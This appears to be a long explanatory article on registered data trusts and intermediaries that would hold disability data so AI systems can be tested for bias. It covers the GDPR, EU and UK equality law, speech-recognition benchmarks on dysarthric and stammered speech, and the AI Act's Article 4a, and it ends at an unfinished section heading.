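# Data trusts and registered intermediaries for disability data in AI testing

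## The 2021 proposal for trusted spaces and the law behind it

AI systems that transcribe speech, score job applicants or help cars detect what is on the road can work badly for people with disabilities, often because developers trained them on too few examples from such people. To measure how badly, testers need to know who has which disability, but many people have good reason to keep that private. One proposed solution is a trusted space, an arrangement in which people can disclose disability information under enforceable legal protection so that others can use it to check how AI systems treat people with disabilities.

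Reuben Binns and Reuben Kirkham proposed trusted spaces in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness for People with Disabilities?* (2021). Binns is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who had worked for a regulator on applying data protection law to AI. Kirkham, at Monash University, works at the intersection of discrimination law and assistive technology design. They wrote mainly about UK law, which then still closely matched EU law on data protection and equality.

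### What they proposed

Binns and Kirkham saw both benefits and risks in sharing disability data. Designers could use it to build products that include more people, but an insurer's algorithm could use it to discriminate without anyone noticing. People with invisible impairments in particular often don't disclose them, because they fear unlawful treatment or doubt that the recipient will be discreet. Binns and Kirkham argued that data protection law can make disclosure a reasonable risk if organisations apply the rules robustly and regulators enforce them, though they acknowledged that these conditions may well not be met. They also thought that some people might disclose more readily to software than to a human reader.

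Binns and Kirkham wrote that the spaces could take various forms, including data trusts and intermediaries. In a data trust, a trustee manages data or data rights for beneficiaries and owes them loyalty. An intermediary stands between the people who supply data and the organisations that want to use it. Binns and Kirkham wanted such a body to stay separate from commercial exploitation, register with public authorities and accept their monitoring.

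The body proposed in 2021 would have two uses. While a developer is still building a system, it would supply disability datasets for testing, and assistive technology researchers would be among those looking after the data. Once the system is in use, the body would support regular, repeated checks for discrimination. The second use is more ambitious because a test before release covers one version of a system and one sample of people, whereas repeated checks follow the system's decisions about real people as the software and the population change.

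Binns and Kirkham cited the questions and answers that accompanied the European Commission's proposed *Data Governance Act* (2020), which was meant to make more data available by raising trust in data intermediaries. The Brussels Times (2020) quoted the Commission's rule that, to stay neutral, an intermediary "cannot deal in the data on its own account". This is close to the separation from commerce that Binns and Kirkham asked for, although the Commission was writing about data sharing in general. The EU has since adopted the Act.

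### The interview that a machine scores

The article's legal analysis uses one example throughout, in which an employer uses an AI service to score video interviews. In the system's training data, certain speech patterns were associated with weaker candidates. If an applicant has a speech impairment, such as a stammer, the system may misclassify its effects as those patterns and give the applicant a lower score. This can happen without anyone intending it, and quite possibly without anyone knowing. The EU's AI Act calls the company that developed the service the provider and the employer the deployer.

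The same harm can arise from a simple time limit, without any subtle pattern in training data. In *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business imagines an applicant whose stutter takes their answer fifteen seconds past the limit, so the algorithm discards the application.

A real complaint from the United States resembles the example. According to Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), civil rights lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal employment equality agency on behalf of D.K., an Indigenous and Deaf woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. She had held seasonal jobs at the software company Intuit since 2019, with good feedback and a bonus every year. In 2024 her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a manager's post. The application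 required a video interview on HireVue's platform, which transcribes answers by automatic speech recognition. She asked for an accommodation and did not get one. After rejecting her, Intuit advised her to "practice active listening". Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) also reports an allegation that the platform did not subtitle all the spoken questions and instructions. These are one side's claims, and they concern race as well as disability.

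### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly. It divides responsibility between data controllers, which decide why and how to process data, and data processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. In the interview example, the employer is a controller because it decides to score applicants and for what purpose. The vendor is a processor if it only scores them on the employer's instructions, but if it also keeps the recordings to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use. Under these definitions, a trusted space that decides who may test what would also be a controller, with all of a controller's duties.

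Article 9 of the GDPR gives the strictest protection to what lawyers call special category data, which includes health data. Binns and Kirkham point to a recital of the regulation that counts disability as part of health, and they note that a file can fall into this category without naming a condition if it reveals one. A recording in which an applicant stammers may therefore qualify even if nobody has written down that they stammer. Article 9 prohibits processing such data, with ten exceptions. Explicit consent is the simplest exception, but consent has to be free, and an applicant can hardly refuse an employer freely. The harder question is which exceptions could permit a bias test.

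The regulation also ties data to the purpose for which the controller collected it. In Binns and Kirkham's example, an organisation that gathers disability data to check whether its system makes more errors for people with disabilities cannot then use the data for advertising. So the law already provides part of the separation from commerce that they wanted for trusted spaces, but it constrains each controller only as far as a regulator or claimant enforces it.

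### Equality law and its exception for disability

In employment, the main EU text is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000). Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds such as disability, as when an employer rejects every applicant who discloses a stammer. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule to everyone, such as scoring all applicants on fluency, when it puts people with a particular disability at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. That defence might succeed for a newsreader's job, but it is hard to see how it could for a warehouse job.

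Handing the decision to a computer changes none of this. The employer answers for the scores it relies on.

Disability law adds a duty that other equality law mostly lacks. The employer must take suitable steps to remove the disadvantage for a particular disabled person, up to the point where the burden becomes disproportionate. EU texts call this reasonable accommodation, and the UK's Equality Act 2010 calls it reasonable adjustment. For the applicant with a stammer, the step might be an interview with a human being. UK courts have read the duty generously, and an adjustment can be reasonable even if it offers "just a prospect" of working. But the duty applies only if the employer knows, or ought to know, of the disability, so an applicant who is afraid to disclose it may never trigger the duty. UK service providers face a stricter rule and must plan ahead for disabled customers they have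 not yet met.

Section 13 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 also prevents a person without a disability from complaining of direct discrimination merely because someone treats disabled people better. Protection against sex discrimination, by contrast, covers both sexes, so an employer that favours women discriminates against men. The UK's highest court explained in 2004 that disability law is different because it treats the differences between disabled people and others as relevant and expects adjustments for them, which "necessarily entails an element of more favourable treatment". The EU directive is more cautious. It allows member states to keep or adopt measures that promote the integration of disabled people at work.

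Developers who find that an AI system underrates one racial group hesitate to correct the scores by group, because the correction may itself be direct discrimination. UK equality law does allow an employer to discount or reweight the scores of people with speech impairments if its interview software underrates them, but data protection law restricts this. When software alone makes a decision as serious as a job rejection, the GDPR allows it to use disability status only with explicit consent or on a ground of substantial public interest, and Binns and Kirkham concede that an employer may have neither. This restriction does not apply to comparing two groups' scores afterwards, because nobody's disability status is used in the decision about that person.

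### Why complaints by individuals are not enough

These rights are strong on paper, but Binns and Kirkham name weak enforcement as the main problem with disability discrimination law. Enforcement depends on a person with a disability bringing a case, with little legal help available and, in UK claims against service providers, the risk of paying the other side's costs. The EU directive has the same basic design. Member states must make enforcement procedures available to people who consider themselves wronged, and must let associations with a legitimate interest act for or alongside a complainant who agrees. The complainant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination before the burden of proof passes to the employer.

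Software makes that first step difficult. A rejected applicant can use the GDPR to ask the employer for a copy of the interview and the score. Binns and Kirkham suggest that an explanation of which passages lowered the score could also help, if those turn out to be the passages where the applicant stammered. But the applicant still has only one score, and finding out whether the system marks down people who stammer requires many. The employer has those scores but often has no reliable record of who stammers, because people keep it quiet for the reasons already given.

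The law would allow the comparison as evidence if someone could make it. The directive's preamble allows national rules that let complainants prove indirect discrimination with statistics. The UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that a complainant need not explain why a practice disadvantages a group, only show that it does. The ruling is particularly well suited to AI, because the reason for a score may lie in a model that nobody can readily interpret.

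D.K.'s lawyers gave no such figures in their published account. Public Justice describes her work record and cites research on the type of speech technology involved, which often fails with deaf speakers, but does not report a measured gap between deaf and hearing applicants on HireVue's own system. More recently the ACLU (2026), the American civil liberties organisation, asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, a hiring test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test's design closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and so may screen out autistic applicants. That is a good reason to investigate, and an investigator with the right data could establish whether the test does screen them out, and how many.

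Binns and Kirkham propose evaluating practices across a population. Organisations could check their own systems, and researchers or advocates could investigate from outside, without sending identifiable individuals' records off for analysis. They add that because the GDPR explicitly provides a route for handling disability data, an employer can no longer easily argue that checking its software would intrude unreasonably on people's privacy. Population figures do not decide an individual case, since a strong claim must still show that this claimant suffered a disadvantage. But they could establish the presumption that shifts the burden of proof, and an employer could use them to find a problem before anyone sues.

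Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability rights scholar, questions whether more disability data is the remedy. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), she argues that disability varies so much, and its subgroups are so small, that representative data may be unattainable for some people, and that the same rarity makes them easy to identify in any dataset. She also warns of pressure on people to disclose their disabilities. Her argument is strongest against collecting data to train fairer models. A test can be useful even when no amount of data would fix the system, because an employer that learns of a large gap can stop using the software. But small groups are a problem for tests too, since an average over all applicants with speech impairments could look acceptable while people with one rare condition fail every time.

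### What the proposal leaves open

Binns and Kirkham gave the bodies a single paragraph and did not design one. They did not choose between a trust and an intermediary, discuss money, or name the authority that would keep the register, which might be a data protection regulator, an equality body or something new. The condition that the bodies be separate from commerce needs the most work, because in their own example the vendor is a business, the employer may well be one, and both would want the data the body holds.

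Binns and Kirkham suggested disabled people's organisations, which are led by people with disabilities, as distinct from charities that serve them, for the role of trusted third party. UK law already gives non-profit bodies that support people with a particular disability a special ground for processing disability data. Binns and Kirkham envisaged these organisations evaluating systems, taking part in impact assessments and supporting group litigation, but did not say whether the organisations should also hold the data.

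The two uses need different data. To test the interview software before release, the body needs recordings of people who stammer, which willing volunteers could provide. To check the software once an employer is using it, the body needs to know which of the actual applicants stammer, and someone who would happily record a sample may refuse to be identified in this way.

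## What disability data a test needs and why it is scarce

Sample data are recordings, images or text that people with disabilities supply for trying out a system, such as the volunteers' recordings for testing interview software before release. Status labels are records of who has which disability, which allow a tester to compare a system's decisions between groups. One recording can be used to test many products, while a status label helps only with testing decisions about the person it describes.

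Some failures can be detected only if the data records who has a disability. Binns and Kirkham mention lenders whose models associate correct capitalisation in a loan application with creditworthiness. An applicant with dyslexia may lose points for capitalisation errors unrelated to whether they would repay. Testing the model on samples of dyslexic writing would not reveal the mistake, because the model processes the text as its developers intended. The lender would have to know which borrowers have dyslexia and compare their scores with their repayments.

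### What speech samples have shown

In 2019, much of what researchers said about AI failing people with disabilities was still conjecture. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) went through the main types of AI and listed likely failures. Face analysis might misread the expression of someone with autism, a self-driving car might misjudge how a wheelchair user moves, and a check for bots might flag people who use screen readers because they take longer over a task. The paper, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a research agenda of identifying such risks, testing them, building benchmark datasets, and inventing new methods where existing ones fall short.

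Some of the clearest measurements now come from speech recognition. Testers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On typical speech this rate is below 5%. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services, including models from OpenAI and Google, on 732 utterances from eight speakers with dysarthria, a disorder in which neurological damage impairs control of the muscles used for speaking. The leading services had error rates of 1 to 2% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service had an error rate above 51% for the four with severe dysarthria. Four people are too few to represent everyone with severe dysarthria, but a failure by all eight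 services is unlikely to be due to one weak product.

*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) compared the value of samples with the value of knowing a diagnosis in a much larger experiment, using 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, the largest collection of dysarthric speech. The best of 25 recent systems had an error rate of 13.4%. The researchers then gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis, and in some runs added clinicians' ratings of the person's speech. This barely helped and often made the transcripts worse. When they gave two models another speaker's clinical details instead, the transcripts were about as accurate as with the correct details.

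Moure and colleagues cut one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7% by training it further on the recordings, always testing it on speakers whose recordings were not used in training. Adding the clinical details brought the rate to 6.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They attribute the original poor results to the lack of similar recordings in the models' training data.

A sample also needs a correct transcript, and stammered speech has two, one of the words uttered and one of the words intended. If a speaker says "and I got I I got it", meaning "and I got it", a system that prints the short version makes no errors against the intended words but drops three of the seven uttered, an error rate of 43%. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 speech recognisers against both kinds of transcript on 3,430 clips of people who stammer. An NVIDIA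 model came first at transcribing every sound, with an error rate of 17%, but fifth at recovering the intended words, with 27%. For a job interview the intended words are presumably what matters, since a transcript full of repetitions could lower the candidate's score. But the systems that are good at recovering them can also produce words the speaker never said. The best of them turned one speaker's "I had therapy" into "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", which an employer might read as confusion.

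A test that reuses sentences the developer has trained on will also make a product look better than it is. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry to a competition based on Speech Accessibility Project data. The system got 7.81% of characters wrong, against 15.26% for the organisers' baseline. Its error rate was 2.58% on sentences that had appeared in its training data and 6.42% on new ones. Whether the speaker had appeared in the training data mattered less.

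### Why balancing the data works poorly

When a face recognition system works badly for women, developers usually start by collecting more pictures of women until the dataset is balanced. Half the population can supply them, and developers can check the result by comparing two large groups. Binns and Kirkham point out that such categories are never as uniform as this approach assumes, and that the assumption is least accurate for disability. They quote the accessibility researcher Shari Trewin, who wrote that balancing is harder for disability "because there are so many forms and degrees of disability".

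All eight of Alsayegh and Masood's speakers share the label "dysarthria", but a leading speech service recognized some speakers' words almost perfectly and got most of what others said wrong. A dataset in which half the speakers have dysarthria could still be of little use to a developer if most of those cases are mild.

The groups are also small. Dysarthria affects an estimated 170 people in every 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 17 people with dysarthria, with mixed causes and severities. Collectors therefore have to seek these speakers out. The Speech Accessibility Project has recorded 959 speakers whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease, ALS (a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. If they were spread evenly over the five conditions, three degrees of severity and two sexes, each of the 30 groups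 would have about 32 people. They are not spread evenly, and Moure and colleagues found no stroke patients among the recordings that clinicians had rated. Other languages have less data, and *S-DiverSe* (2026), which introduces a Spanish collection, describes the lack of large, high-quality datasets as a central obstacle even in English.

Disability also changes over time, unlike most of the categories developers usually balance. The speech of someone with ALS may deteriorate within months, so testing on an old recording can overstate how well a system will work for that person now. Guo and colleagues note that tiredness and medication timing can change how a person moves from day to day, or within a day. Many people have more than one disability, and nobody can be sure that a dataset covers every relevant group.

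An average can hide a group for which a system always fails, so testers should report results separately for each group, however small, and say how many people are in it. Separate models might help some of the people for whom the general model fails, but Guo and colleagues feared that this would create two tiers, in which some people have to train a system before they can use it.

### Tests with invented applicants

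Researchers can test some hiring systems without any real person's disability data. They write two versions of the same CV, mention a disability in one, and ask a language model to choose between them. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, adding items such as a disability leadership award to an otherwise identical CV. An extra award should not lower a CV's ranking, but the model consistently ranked the CVs with disability-related honours lower, according to the University of Washington (2024), where the team worked. Instructing the model in writing not to be ableist reduced the bias for all but one of the disabilities tested.

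In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested five language models with the disability question that many American employers ask applicants on a separate form. Each model chose among three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One candidate had declared a disability, one had declared none, and one had declined to answer. In about 102,000 trials across 16 occupations, all five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Two models chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one with a disability, but GPT-4o mini chose that candidate least often of the three. One model's stated reason was that a candidate without a disability "has built a career without needing accommodations".

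The models were small and had to choose one of three otherwise identical candidates. A slight bias can decide every tie, whereas in real hiring it might matter only between close candidates. The experiment also assumes that the employer gives the model the answers on the form, which a careful employer would not do. It is still good evidence that these models count disability against a candidate, because nothing else differed between the three.

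In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. They then used another model, checked against experts' judgements, to look for eight kinds of harmful language. At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about candidates with disabilities and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. Commercial filters for toxic language flagged none of the conversations. The 43.3% figure rests on only 60 conversations, and its size suggests the measure also catches remarks with little to do with disability. The measure also counts it as harm to say that a blind candidate can be just as productive "with the right tools". The results show that models dwell on a disability once they know of it, but not that they would reject the candidate.

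Disability is still easy to leave out of such work. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs to compare two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, but includes no version for disability, although it cites a review of experiments on human recruiters that found discrimination against candidates with disabilities at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity.

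Invented applicants are an inexpensive way to test a language model that reads CVs. They are much less useful for testing a system that analyses voices or faces, because the tester needs recordings of real people. They also cannot show what happened to real applicants.

### Why people keep their status private

A test that compares an AI system's results for disabled and non-disabled people requires someone to hold records of who is disabled, and many people will not supply this information. Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor (2024), in *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data*, a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, give several reasons besides the fear of discrimination that Binns and Kirkham described. Some people feel ashamed after a lifetime of hearing that disability is a misfortune. Those who become disabled late in life may be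 grieving or in denial. Others wonder whether they are disabled enough to claim scarce help. One survey cited in the report found that 64% of adults had a health condition or impairment, but only 12% identified as a person with a disability.

Job applicants have particular reason not to disclose a disability. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) reviews research showing that candidates often hide or play down differences in their speech because they fear discrimination. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, one neurodivergent participant asks employers to spread long interview rounds over several days but presents this as a scheduling problem. The participant gets the adjustment, and the employer's records show no disability. Some people who stammer can hide it even in a recording. *Cripping AI* (2026) describes how a speaker can sound fluent by replacing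 every word they are about to block on. A clinical measure that counts interruptions would miss the stammer, although the speaker may have given a vaguer answer than they wanted to.

Nondisclosure matters more when the disability is rare. Suppose that half of all applicants pass an AI interview but only 30% of those with dysarthria do. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need nearly 50 applicants with dysarthria for a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap. If dysarthria were as common among applicants as in the general population, the employer would need about 28,000 applicants, and every one with dysarthria would have to disclose it. Few employers hire on that scale. Pooling results from several employers that use the same software would make it easier to reach these numbers, which is a reason for someone other than the employer to hold the disability labels.

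### Who counts as disabled

Even if everyone answered candidly, the number of people counted as disabled would depend on the question. The Washington Group, a body of statisticians set up under the United Nations, designed a short set of questions for censuses. Interviewers ask how much difficulty people have with six everyday functions, including seeing, walking and communicating, and people answer on a scale from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". The standard count includes only those who report "a lot of difficulty" or worse with at least one function.

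The US Census Bureau, which asks yes-or-no questions, proposed switching to graded questions of this kind in 2023. Aboulafia and colleagues report that, according to experts and disability advocates, the change would have cut the official number of Americans with disabilities by nearly 40%. The bureau dropped the plan after protests. By that estimate, nearly two in five people previously counted as disabled would have moved into the comparison group in research that uses census data.

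The EU's main indicator defines disability broadly. Interviewers ask whether a health problem has limited a person for at least six months in activities people usually do, and the count includes people who are limited "but not severely". On this measure, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, finds that roughly a quarter of people aged 16 and over have a disability.

Benefit records use a narrower definition of disability, though they look more reliable because an official has checked each case. The US Social Security Administration pays disability benefits only to people who cannot do substantial work because of a condition that is likely to last at least a year or end in death. Its records therefore leave out most people with disabilities who work or could work, the people hiring software is most likely to score.

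Someone with a moderate stammer could be missing from all of these counts. They may report only "some difficulty" in communicating, and they may not think of a stammer as a health problem. They have a job, so they draw no benefit. They may say they aren't disabled when asked. The Americans with Disabilities Act could still protect them, because it covers impairments that limit a major life activity and people whom others perceive as impaired.

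In *Disability data futures*, Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024) argue that questions about functioning miss many people with chronic illnesses, long COVID or psychiatric disabilities. They also cite a review of thirty national surveys by the US government, none of which had a protocol for making data collection accessible to people with disabilities. Swenor also co-wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology report, so the two sources are not independent, but a survey that blind people cannot complete will undercount them whatever questions it includes.

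A body that tests AI systems does not need to settle what disability is. To test interview software, it can ask people whether they stammer, whether strangers or phone systems misunderstand them, and how often. The answers describe the difference the software might mishandle, though they would not help estimate how many people in a country have disabilities. To test a CV-screening model, the body would need to ask about other things, such as long gaps in employment caused by illness. Labels collected for one audit may therefore not suit the next.

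### The objection to collecting more

Some critics think better data is the wrong goal because certain systems should not exist. Binns and Kirkham describe this as an abolitionist approach and accept that data protection and equality law can serve it too. Guo and colleagues wrote that listing a type of AI did not mean they endorsed building it. An interview system that works equally well for people who stammer may still be a bad way to choose a warehouse worker, and certifying it as fair could help to sell it.

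Collecting the data also means watching people more closely, and many applicants already feel watched. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, spoke to 19 people with disabilities about AI hiring interviews. Participants described systems that treat non-disabled behaviour as the norm, intrude on privacy, and leave applicants with less information and control. Asking disabled applicants for a diagnosis as well, to check the system, adds to the intrusion. Aboulafia and colleagues want organisations to collect disability data wherever they already collect data on race or gender, but not through mass surveillance or without people's knowledge or consent.

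They reply to the critics that without data nobody can tell whether a few bad experiences are isolated or part of a pattern, and auditing becomes "minimally useful". Binns and Kirkham similarly argue that there is little evidence on whether most practices disadvantage people with disabilities, which makes those practices harder to challenge. Such evidence helps abolitionists as much as reformers. An error rate above 50% for people with severe dysarthria is a better argument against compulsory voice interviews than a general suspicion of the technology. Binns and Kirkham also note that HireVue, which had said that facial movements could make up 29% of a candidate's score, stopped analysing faces after an outside audit.

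The reply is weaker when people object to a system's purpose. People who think no employer should infer personality from a face don't need to know the error rate, and no one should have to disclose a disability to help them make that case. If the dispute is about whether a system fails people, the evidence so far suggests starting with the data that burdens them least. Invented CVs require no disclosure, speech samples can be collected without revealing anything to an employer, and disability status labels aren't needed until someone checks real decisions.

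## When the law allows disability data to be used for bias testing

Under the GDPR, an organisation that wants to record who stammers must meet two conditions. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for handling any personal data, such as consent, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest. Because disability counts as health data, the organisation also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. Most of the debate about bias testing concerns Article 9, but a test can also breach Article 6.

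An organisation that keeps disability data for testing (a holding body) is in a different legal position from the employer that uses interview software or the vendor that developed it. Explicit consent rarely works for the employer but can work well for the holding body. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2026 to make bias testing easier, is less useful to holding bodies than to employers and vendors because it does not mention organisations that hold data on behalf of others.

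### Consent to an employer and consent to a holding body

A volunteer who stammers can record sentences for a holding body once it has explained who will use the recording and why. Her consent is freely given because she loses nothing by refusing. If an employer asks her to declare the stammer to check its interview software, she may fear that refusing will count against her. That fear makes her consent invalid, even if the employer means well. Binns and Kirkham add that consent also fails when a company makes it a condition of using a service, or when a public body asks for it from people who depend on that body. A benefits office that wants to test its claims software therefore has the same problem as the employer.

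A disabled people's organisation could run into the same problem if it also arranges someone's home care or handles their benefits appeal, because that person may not feel able to refuse a request for data. The organisation would have to keep data collection separate from its other services and make it clear that its help doesn't depend on agreeing to the request.

People can withdraw consent at any time, so a body that compares products on a fixed set of recordings may have to remove some recordings between one year's test and the next. Consent must also be specific. Someone who agreed to tests of dictation software has not agreed to tests of interview software, unless the body explained at the start that it would allow both. For scientific research, however, the GDPR's preamble lets people consent to an area of research without knowing every project in advance.

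Consent works better for collecting sample data than for collecting labels of people's disability status. For a speech test, the body can keep recruiting until it has enough recordings of each kind of stammer. An audit of real hiring decisions, however, needs to cover the people who actually applied. If applicants with an obvious stammer share their status and those who hide their stammer do not, the auditor learns little about how the software treats the second group.

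### Exceptions that do not depend on consent

Binns and Kirkham list several other Article 9 exceptions that could support fairness work, including one for non-profit bodies that handle data about their members or people in regular contact with them. The regulation is narrower than their summary because it requires the body to have a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim and forbids it to disclose the data outside the organisation without the person's consent. A disabled people's organisation that campaigns for its members' rights could argue that its aim is political, but a university or a data trust probably could not. The exception would let the organisation keep a list of members who stammer and invite them to take part in a test, but not pass the list to a software company without their consent.

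The exception for scientific research and statistics is more useful, provided that EU or national law authorises the work and sets safeguards. A university that measures how well speech recognisers transcribe dysarthric speech is a clear case. A vendor running the same test on its own product is a less clear one, though it can argue that the GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as research. An employer that only wants to check its compliance with equality law has a weaker argument. National research laws also differ, so a body that collects recordings in five countries may have to satisfy five sets of rules.

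The exceptions for employment law and health care do not suit a holding body well. An employer can sometimes use disability data to meet its duties under employment law, but the holding body does not employ the people whose data it holds. Clinicians can record a patient's dysarthria to treat it, but that does not entitle anyone to reuse the record to test interview software.

Article 9 also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for it. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lists 23 such reasons, one of which covers monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment. Under that provision, a UK holding body could keep status labels without asking each person for consent, to compare how software treats different groups. A person can still stop the use of their data by writing to the organisation.

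Few EU countries seem to have anything similar. The legal scholar van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, knew of no national law in Europe that allowed organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias in AI. Binns and Kirkham had concluded that data protection law "should not be a barrier" to fairness testing, at least in the UK and places with similar laws. If van Bekkum is right, most of the EU lacked such laws, and explicit consent was often the only legal ground for using the data.

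A member state could still pass such a law for holding bodies. Article 9 would require the law to be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and contain specific safeguards for the people concerned. The public registration and monitoring that Binns and Kirkham proposed could be two of those safeguards.

### Testing a system and feeding it the data

Comparing scores after an employer has made its decisions does not affect any applicant's result. If the comparison shows a gap, the employer might ask the vendor to fix it. The vendor can use disability data to do this in two ways.

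In one approach, the vendor uses labelled recordings during development, for example by training the model under a constraint that limits the gap between groups. The finished model scores new applicants without data on who stammers. In the other approach, the system uses each new applicant's disability status, perhaps by raising the score or by sending the recording to a separate model trained on stammered speech. Binns and Kirkham cite research showing that using the status directly tends to strike a better balance between accuracy and equal results. Direct use also preserves the ranking of applicants within each group.

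Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the use of disability status in fully automated decisions, so the law favours the approach that leaves it out, though that approach may work less well. An employer can rarely rely on consent to use disability status in these decisions, so it would need a ground of substantial public interest. The UK's equality monitoring provision does not provide one, because it excludes processing for "measures or decisions with respect to a particular data subject". The UK ground for non-profit bodies that support people with a particular disability permits decisions about individuals, but an ordinary employer cannot use it.

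An employer may therefore discriminate indirectly if its software ignores the stammer, and breach data protection law if the software takes it into account. Binns and Kirkham accept that some systems may have no lawful use as a result. They think this could be a good outcome where it stops a harmful system whose technical fix is inadequate, but they would regret losing a system that people with disabilities wanted. Instead of using the software, the employer could have a person conduct the interview and make the decision.

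A holding body has its own reason to stay out of live decisions. People who tell it about a disability for testing may be hiding that disability from employers, and a system that adjusts applicants' scores would have to learn their disability status when they apply.

### Who may rely on Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special category data to find and correct bias. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they can seriously affect people's safety or rights, including software used in hiring, lending and decisions about benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a.

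Article 4a relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest and supplies the law that this exception requires. Its first paragraph repeats the earlier permission for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer may now use disability data to test the interview software it rents, and a company may do the same with a customer service chatbot that the Act does not class as high-risk.

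The permission is already in force, but the duty that goes with it starts on 2 December 2027. From then, providers of high-risk hiring systems must examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Union's legislators made the permission available earlier so that providers could prepare. Employers and providers of lower-risk systems have the permission without the duty, because the second paragraph creates no obligation to look for bias.

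The change addresses two of van Bekkum's criticisms of the old rule. He pointed out that a vendor in Greece may rent the same hiring system to employers in several countries without knowing who applies for jobs there, while the employers, who do know, were not allowed to test it. He also read Article 10(5) as covering only bias in the data used for development, which would rule out checks on a system in use. The new second paragraph has no such restriction. It covers any bias likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and it specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs.

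But neither paragraph covers a typical holding body, which is not a provider or a deployer because it doesn't develop the interview software or use it on applicants. It could try to act as a vendor's data processor under the vendor's permission, but the vendor would then decide what happened to the data, which a trusted space is meant to prevent.

### The six conditions

Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all six of its conditions, which are nearly identical to those in the old Article 10(5). The processing must also be strictly necessary. Van Bekkum explains this standard through EU Court of Justice case law, which requires a precisely defined aim and the least intrusive measure that would achieve it. In 2010 the court ruled against publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients because it could imagine less intrusive ways to achieve the same aim. By the same reasoning, an employer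 that needs nearly 50 applicants with dysarthria to detect a large gap in pass rates can justify collecting data on about that many, but not collecting everyone's medical history in case it proves useful.

Condition (a) is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Researchers have used invented CVs to find disability bias in language models, so a vendor of CV-screening software would struggle to show that it needed real applicants' health data to look for the same bias. A vendor of voice software has a better case, since it needs recordings of people whose disabilities affect their speech. Synthetic recordings might help, but the vendor would need real ones to model them on, and van Bekkum notes that it may need the permission for that step too.

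Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key separate. Pseudonymisation works reasonably well for a table of scores and disability labels, but much less well for a recording, because a voice can identify the speaker. Condition (c) adds strict access controls, a log of who has used the data, and confidentiality obligations for the people allowed to see it.

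Condition (d) bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Condition (e) requires the organisation to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Condition (f) requires the organisation to record why it needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough. The data protection authority can ask to see this record, but nobody has to approve the test beforehand.

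Meeting all six conditions satisfies only Article 9, and the organisation still needs a lawful basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum thought that a legal obligation was the most plausible basis, because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias. Article 4a places no such duty on employers, so a private employer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination. It would have to inform applicants and let them object, and van Bekkum warns that the data may no longer be representative if too many object.

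The GDPR's purpose limitation rule also applies. An employer may know that some staff stammer because they asked for an adjustment. Article 4a does not automatically entitle the employer to use those records in a bias test, because the employer collected them for another purpose and must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

### Why a lasting shared dataset needs another ground

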